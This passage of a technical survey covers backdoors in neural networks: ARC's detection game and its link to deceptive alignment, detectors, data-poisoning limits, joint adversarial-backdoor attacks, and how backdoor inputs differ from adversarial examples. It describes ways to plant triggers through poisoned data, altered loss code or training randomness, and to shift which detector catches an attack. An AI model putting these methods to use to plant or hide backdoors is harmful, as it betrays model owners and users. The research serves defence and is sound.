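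Suppose each tree has at most 100 leaves and the defender wants 95% confidence. Reaching a leaf at depth k takes checks on k different bits, so a random input reaches it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 11 or more. There are at most 100 such leaves, and a random input reaches each with probability at most 1/2,048, so the defender rejects less than 5% of random inputs.

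The trigger is a random input for f, so its leaf in f is almost always at depth 10 or less. f and f* classify every input that reaches the trigger's leaf in both trees differently. If the leaf in f* is at depth k, these inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽¹⁰⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs. If ε is one in 4 million, k must be at least 12, and the defender rejects the trigger.

This needs no examples and takes no longer than evaluating the function once, whereas any learner needs many examples. Christiano and colleagues also knew of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone. They call the defence "mechanistic" because it looks at how the function reached its answer. A similar check on Boolean formulas might look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input that this check would miss. On random inputs, every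 gate in the formula receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

### How well the game fits trained networks

The voting theorem covers only inputs drawn at random from ordinary photographs, but real attackers usually choose their triggers, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. Voting may still work, because the retrained networks learn from clean photographs labelled by the suspect network, and the square would probably never appear in those photographs. But an attacker could look for an input that the retrained networks also misclassify, which may not be hard, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

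The guarantee also requires an impractically small ε for large networks. If a network's VC dimension is 10 million, the guarantee beats guessing only when ε is below one in 300 million, which no ordinary test set could confirm. ARC replies that networks learn much better in practice than VC theory predicts, and that a defence based on learning benefits from this too. False alarms would remain a problem, because if the suspect network and the vote are each 95% accurate, they can disagree on up to 10% of clean images.

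Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. With deceptive alignment, nobody draws a trigger at random, and retraining could reproduce the behaviour. ARC therefore suggested changing the rules of the game, for example by limiting the attacker's computing power or letting the defender see the attacker's computation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later update by one of its researchers, explains that ARC now plans to monitor training as it happens, because obfuscation could make the finished weights impossible to analyse. Work on detecting answers produced by unusual mechanisms is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

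### What poisoning can't hide

In the game, the attacker can pick any f* in the family. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that an attacker who only poisons training data has less freedom. To plant a backdoor, training has to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way, so the obfuscated circuits are not a threat when the attacker can only poison labels.

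Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. With the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other lists after training with 10,000 triggers.

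| Rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative triggers with correct labels, and obtaining these may be the hardest part. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by trigger inversion, for backdoors that can require several secret strings at once. With one or two strings, this worked as well as using the true labels. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rule instead of relying on labels alone.

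### Sampling nearby networks

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector similar to the defence that draws an alternative function. It samples many sets of weights close to those of the trained network and records how the loss on the suspect input, measured against the network's original answer, varies across these samples, instead of taking a vote. If the network handles the suspect input in the same way as a set of trusted inputs, the losses on both should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation is suspicious.

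Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored defences on a scale where 1 means the defence stops a perfectly reliable attack without reducing clean accuracy, and 0.5 means it changes nothing. Over 25 combinations of attack and image dataset with 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of the older methods. With 0.1% poisoned, the best averages were only 0.63 and 0.59. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest scores, which a model's owner couldn't do without known triggers.

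The method doesn't assume a random trigger, but it has no guarantee like the voting theorem's. The theoretical argument for it is that a backdoor must depend mostly on changes to the weights that hardly affect clean inputs, because otherwise the owner would notice a loss of accuracy. The method takes much more computation than detectors that run the network once, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check inputs that a cheaper detector has flagged.

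## How backdoor inputs and ordinary adversarial examples compare

An attacker who wants a particular error can change the input, change the classifier, or change both a little. In *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), Pang and colleagues wrote all of these options as a single problem:

minimise over θ: average over x₀ in T of [ min over x of L(θ, x, t) ]

T is the set of images that the attacker wants the network to misclassify, and t is the wrong label for each. The altered image x must stay within distance ε of the original x₀. The altered weights θ may change the network's outputs on other inputs by at most δ.

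- If δ = 0 and T contains one image, the attacker can change only that image. The result is an ordinary adversarial example.
- If ε = 0, the attacker can change only the network, and trains it to misclassify a particular photograph that nobody has touched.
- If all the images in T receive the same change and the same target class, the formula describes a backdoor with a trigger.

### Changing the input and the network together

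Pang and colleagues compare the attacks by their fidelity and specificity. An attack has high fidelity if the altered image still resembles the original, and high specificity if the altered network classifies all other inputs as it did before. An ordinary adversarial example gives up some fidelity, while an attack that changes only the network gives up some specificity.

To study attacks that give up a little of both, they chose 1,000 test images from each of four datasets and a random wrong label for each image. Their method alternates between running a projected gradient attack on the image and retraining the network on its usual data mixed with copies of the attacked image. It usually converges within 20 rounds.

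On traffic signs, the attacker could almost halve the damage that poisoning alone does to accuracy on other inputs by using a perturbation only 5% as large as a pure gradient attack needs. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the damage of a pure poisoning attack reduced the necessary perturbation by 37%. However, the absolute reduction in damage can be tiny. Poisoning alone lowered accuracy on traffic signs by only 0.27 percentage points, so almost halving that loss improves accuracy by little more than a tenth of a point.

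The explanation is geometric. For a network to misclassify an unmodified image, its class boundary has to bulge outwards until it encloses that image, and any other input inside the bulge changes class too. If the attacker moves the image a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the bulge needs only 1 − z of its former height. Pang and colleagues model the bulge as a slice of a sphere. In d dimensions, the volume of a shallow slice shrinks to about (1 − z)^((d+1)/2) of its former size, which is 7% when d = 50 and z = 0.1. Real images have thousands of dimensions, for which the model predicts a far larger reduction than the experiments found, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

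Combining the two changes can also make an attack stronger. On photographs of skin lesions, a gradient attack with 20% of the usual perturbation gave the wrong class an average confidence of about 0.25. Poisoning with 20% of the usual damage gave about 0.4, and the joint attack gave more than 0.8. The joint attack uses both the perturbation and the poisoning budgets, so some improvement was to be expected.

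Pang and colleagues then retrained the poisoned skin-lesion networks on adversarial examples. Afterward, ordinary gradient attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the jointly prepared images succeeded almost 80% of the time, even though their perturbation limit was 30 times smaller. A similar repair by Niu and colleagues worked well against triggers shared by many images. Retraining may have worked less well here because each weakness applied to only one image.

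An attacker can also influence which kind of detector is more likely to catch the attack. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, Pang and colleagues raised the input perturbation from zero to 35% of what a pure gradient attack needs. One detector of unusual inputs then caught 53% of the attacks, up from 17%, while a detector that looks for sharp bends in the network's loss caught 44%, down from 63%.

### Four claims about backdoors

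Goldwasser and colleagues name four differences between their backdoors and the adversarial examples that arise naturally in training. All four hold for at least one of their constructions, but most don't hold for backdoors in general.

*A backdoor can exist even if honest training would leave no adversarial examples.* The signature construction proves this, because an attacker can add it to any classifier. No known training method removes all adversarial examples, so a real backdoored network will have both weaknesses, but they can vary separately. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, trained an ImageNet network to resist the patches that Neural Cleanse finds. Neural Cleanse then needed a larger pattern to change the output than it did for a clean network, but the planted trigger still worked 99.94% of the time.

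The claim is about the training method, not the finished network. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a network with a valid certificate that no small change affects its answer can't have a backdoor that a small change activates. The certificate doesn't cover much larger changes to the picture, such as a sticker or a real object in the scene.

The signature backdoor requires a secret to use, but not all backdoors do. Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-features backdoor "highly replicable" because anyone who sees one input and its altered version can recover the key. Tilted classifiers have no secret, and an outsider can often find a substitute for a learned patch.

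Sun and colleagues tested how much skill that takes. They recruited 15 people with a background in computer science and basic knowledge of machine learning, and gave five of them adversarial images from smoothed versions of the networks. These five recognised poisoned networks correctly 89% of the time. The patches they cut from the images worked on 97% of pictures in poisoned networks and caused errors on 6% of pictures in clean ones. The groups were small, and the networks came from the simplest round of the TrojAI contest. Sun and colleagues' own patches had an average success rate of 98.76% in that round and 82.20% in the hardest one they tried, leaving out triggers that filter the whole picture.

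An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the random numbers used in training. Both of Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature constructions do this, but only in networks whose first layer keeps its random weights.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found another way to plant a backdoor, by changing only the code that computes the loss. During training, this code copies the images, puts the trigger on the copies, gives them wrong labels and adds their loss to the normal loss. The attacker never sees the data or the finished network. The owner's dataset stays clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack, but a proof of honest training would expose the altered code.

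*A backdoor can need a far smaller perturbation.* Goldwasser and colleagues compare a backdoor perturbation of about d^ε, where ε is a small constant, with about √d for natural adversarial examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55. The √d figure comes from theorems that a typical random point lies within roughly √d of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, so it is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. For images with values between 0 and 1, this limit is trivially true, because no two such images are more than √d apart.

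In practice, gradient attacks need smaller perturbations than many planted triggers. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74. A white 5-by-5 square on a mid-grey background changes 75 values by 0.5, which gives a length of 4.3.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain that this is because a gradient attack only has to move one image across the nearest boundary, while a fixed trigger has to move every image into the same class. Their paper, *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, is an early version of the comparison of four detectors described above.

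Comparing attackers who work under the same conditions gives better support for the claim that tampering can make an attack smaller. With fixed patterns, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a single-pixel trigger in an ImageNet network, whereas the natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in VGG16 changed about 22 by 22 pixels. With perturbations computed separately for each image, tilting reduced the size needed by a factor of 22. Many attackers don't use tampering to make their attacks smaller, however.

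### Where the attacker does the work

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also published a table comparing backdoors with adversarial examples. They regard a pixel-pattern backdoor as an inferior version of a universal perturbation, because the attacker has to change both the model and the input to get the same result. But backdoors also have an advantage, since someone who poisons data or code can choose the pattern without seeing the network.

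Their table is too strict in limiting small, universal patterns to backdoors, since Tao and colleagues' natural patch for VGG16 is also small and universal.

A more lasting difference is that a backdoor attacker may not have to change the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier of film reviews to rate every review that mentions a certain name as positive, so any critic who writes that name sets off the backdoor. They also built a network that counts the faces in a photograph but identifies particular people when a trigger is present. Some adversarial examples can also make a network perform a different task, but according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the perturbation then covers almost 90% of the image.

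### Measurements of stability

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, measured how stable networks' predictions are under noise, both for inputs with planted triggers and for inputs with universal perturbations. They made 250 copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and computed the entropy of the network's labels for them, which is 0 when all the copies get the same label.

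They then tested whether these scores could separate batches of altered images from batches of clean ones. For planted triggers, the AUROC was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Triggered images were more stable than clean ones, and the better a trigger worked, the more stable they were. The CIFAR-10 networks were only about 60% accurate on clean images, which may have made those images unusually unstable, but the Fashion MNIST networks reached about 90% and showed the same difference.

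For universal perturbations, the AUROC was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on the clothing pictures. The test was almost always wrong on CIFAR-10 because the scores of perturbed images varied more than those of clean images, whereas the scores of triggered images had varied less. Grosse and colleagues call the results for universal perturbations inconclusive.

A further experiment showed that the stability doesn't depend on tampering. Grosse and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on clean and backdoored networks and added the patterns it found to test images. Each pattern caused all the images to be classified as its target class, and the test flagged every pattern as a backdoor, including those from clean networks. The universal perturbations, by contrast, only had to change labels and could move different images to different classes. The stability seems to arise when a pattern overrides everything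 else in the picture in favour of one class, whether or not anybody planted it.

Jin and colleagues added noise to the weights of the network's last layers instead of to the input. With a little noise, the labels of adversarial examples often changed, while those of clean and triggered images stayed the same. With more noise, the labels of most clean images changed too, but those of most triggered images still did not. The adversarial examples came from the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest possible perturbation, so they were very close to the decision boundary. A stronger perturbation would probably have made them more stable.

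The table gives AUROC for two of their four detectors. One counts label changes across 100 noisy copies of the network, which are given more noise for triggered images than for adversarial ones. The other measures how far an input's features lie from those of clean images with the same label.

| Network and trigger | Noisy copies: adversarial | Noisy copies: triggered | Feature distance: adversarial | Feature distance: triggered |
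|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Faces, square | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Faces, watermark over the whole image | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Feature distance detected square triggers much better than it detected adversarial examples, but it did worse on the watermark. Jin and colleagues also found a strong similarity between backdoor inputs and adversarial examples. The activations of both resembled those of the original class in the early layers and switched to resembling those of the wrong class only in deeper layers. The researchers could not use this switch to tell the two kinds of input apart.

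### Undoing a trigger with a gradient attack

If a trigger places an image firmly in the target class, it should be harder for a gradient attack to move the image to another class. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found this in convolutional networks, and they looked inside vision transformers to see why. They computed a backdoor direction for every layer, much as Abad and colleagues did for the last inner layer.

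After 15 steps of an attack on triggered CIFAR-100 images, roughly 20% to 50% returned to their original class, out of 100 possible classes. In the later layers, the attack had moved the activations strongly against the backdoor direction, even for images that ended up in some other class. The extra steps therefore seem to cancel the trigger's internal signal.

Attacks started from clean images followed the backdoor direction in the middle layers for WaNet and one other faint trigger, but not for patches. This makes sense because a perturbation limited to 8/255 can resemble a faint trigger more easily than a bright square. The result also suggests that the trigger type and the number of classes both affect whether wrong labels concentrate on the target class.

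Karayalçin and colleagues also removed the direction from the weights of 33 networks. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Abad and colleagues recommend this kind of repair. It requires the trigger, which a network's owner rarely has, and the figures cover only the planted triggers. Still, a learned backdoor appears much easier to separate from a network's normal work than its ordinary weaknesses are, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by several points.

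### Transfer to other networks

*BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors with weak triggers, notes that universal perturbations, like other adversarial examples, often work on models with different designs and training methods.

A planted pattern usually has no effect on a network that didn't learn it. When Grosse and colleagues put an unfamiliar trigger on clothing pictures, the network still classified 89% of them correctly and gave the attacker's label to 9%, about the rate expected from guessing. But another network may get the same backdoor if its developers train it on the same poisoned images, copy the same weights or use the same altered code.

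The table combines these results with those of the earlier sections.

| Property | Ordinary adversarial example | Backdoor input |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Flaws left by ordinary training | Somebody's change to the data, weights, code, architecture or random numbers |
| Access the attacker needs | The input, plus the weights, many queries or a similar network | A hand in making the classifier, and usually the input |
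| Secret | None | Essential for signature backdoors; for many others, a search or one example is enough |
| One input or many | Usually one; universal perturbations and patches work on many | Usually many; a planted neuron may serve only one |
| Perturbation size | Very small for a single image, larger for a fixed pattern | Anything from no change to a conspicuous sticker |
| Survival under noise | Usually poor, better for patches and strong attacks | Good for patches, poor for some faint triggers and plain signatures |
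| Transfer | Often works on other networks | Rarely works on networks without the same tampering |
| Retraining on clean data | The weakness remains | Training from scratch removes learned triggers and weight edits, but not architectural backdoors |
| Detectors | Tests for labels that change too easily | Tests for labels that change too little, and checks of the training data or weights |

### Cases on the border

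An attacker can use a natural weakness as a trigger. Li and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on a clean network and then used it to poison CIFAR-10. Some images with this perturbation would have fooled an honestly trained network too. By the definition used here, those are ordinary adversarial examples and the others are backdoor inputs, though all carry the same pattern. Li and colleagues say pruning may not remove such a backdoor, because pruning relies on the backdoor being in neurons that clean images hardly use, while a universal perturbation acts on all the neurons.

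*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes AdvTrojan, which works only if the attacker has planted a backdoor during training and also adds an adversarial perturbation to the input. An owner who tests the network with ordinary adversarial examples may conclude that it is robust. AdvTrojan's inputs are backdoor inputs, since they fail without the tampering, but the attacker prepares them much like ordinary adversarial examples. The same is true of the inputs used against tilted classifiers and in the joint attacks of Pang and colleagues.

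A film review that happens to mention the chosen name is both a clean input and a backdoor input. Nobody altered it to cause an error, but the classifier gets it wrong because of tampering. A detector that looks for signs of manipulation in the text would find none.

The patterns that Neural Cleanse finds in clean networks are fixed, send every image to one class and withstand noise, but nobody planted them. *Universal Soldier* (2023), which uses universal perturbations to look for backdoors, explains when such patterns are likely to be confused with planted triggers. In a simple backdoored network for handwritten digits, a search found the trigger for the target class and, for each other class, the distinctive features of that digit. The trigger was the stronger signal. On traffic signs or larger datasets, some natural features may be strong enough to produce patterns about as small as a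 planted trigger.

### What shows in the input and what only its history can settle

An owner with the network and an input can measure the size of the perturbation if the original input is available, check whether the same pattern recurs in other inputs, and test how well the label withstands noise. Backdoor inputs and ordinary adversarial examples overlap on all three measures because each kind varies so much. The tests also don't show who caused the weakness or what access they had, which are facts about the past. Grosse and colleagues conclude that without reliable information about the training, nobody can say for certain whether a pattern that behaves like a trigger was planted.

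A digital signature is an exception, because ordinary training doesn't produce signature checks. If the owner finds one in the network and a misclassified input passes it, the error is almost certainly deliberate.

In other cases, the best evidence would be an honestly trained copy of the same network, but such a copy seldom exists.

The network itself may still hold traces of a backdoor. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measures the marks that ten attacks leave in the image, the features and the weights, and reports that an attack that leaves small marks in one of these places usually leaves larger ones in another. Most of these measurements need clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned examples, so they are better suited to an audit after an attack than to judging an unknown input. Xu and colleagues found that WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors stand out clearly in the features,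 while Grond and another attack, Narcissus, are much less prominent there.
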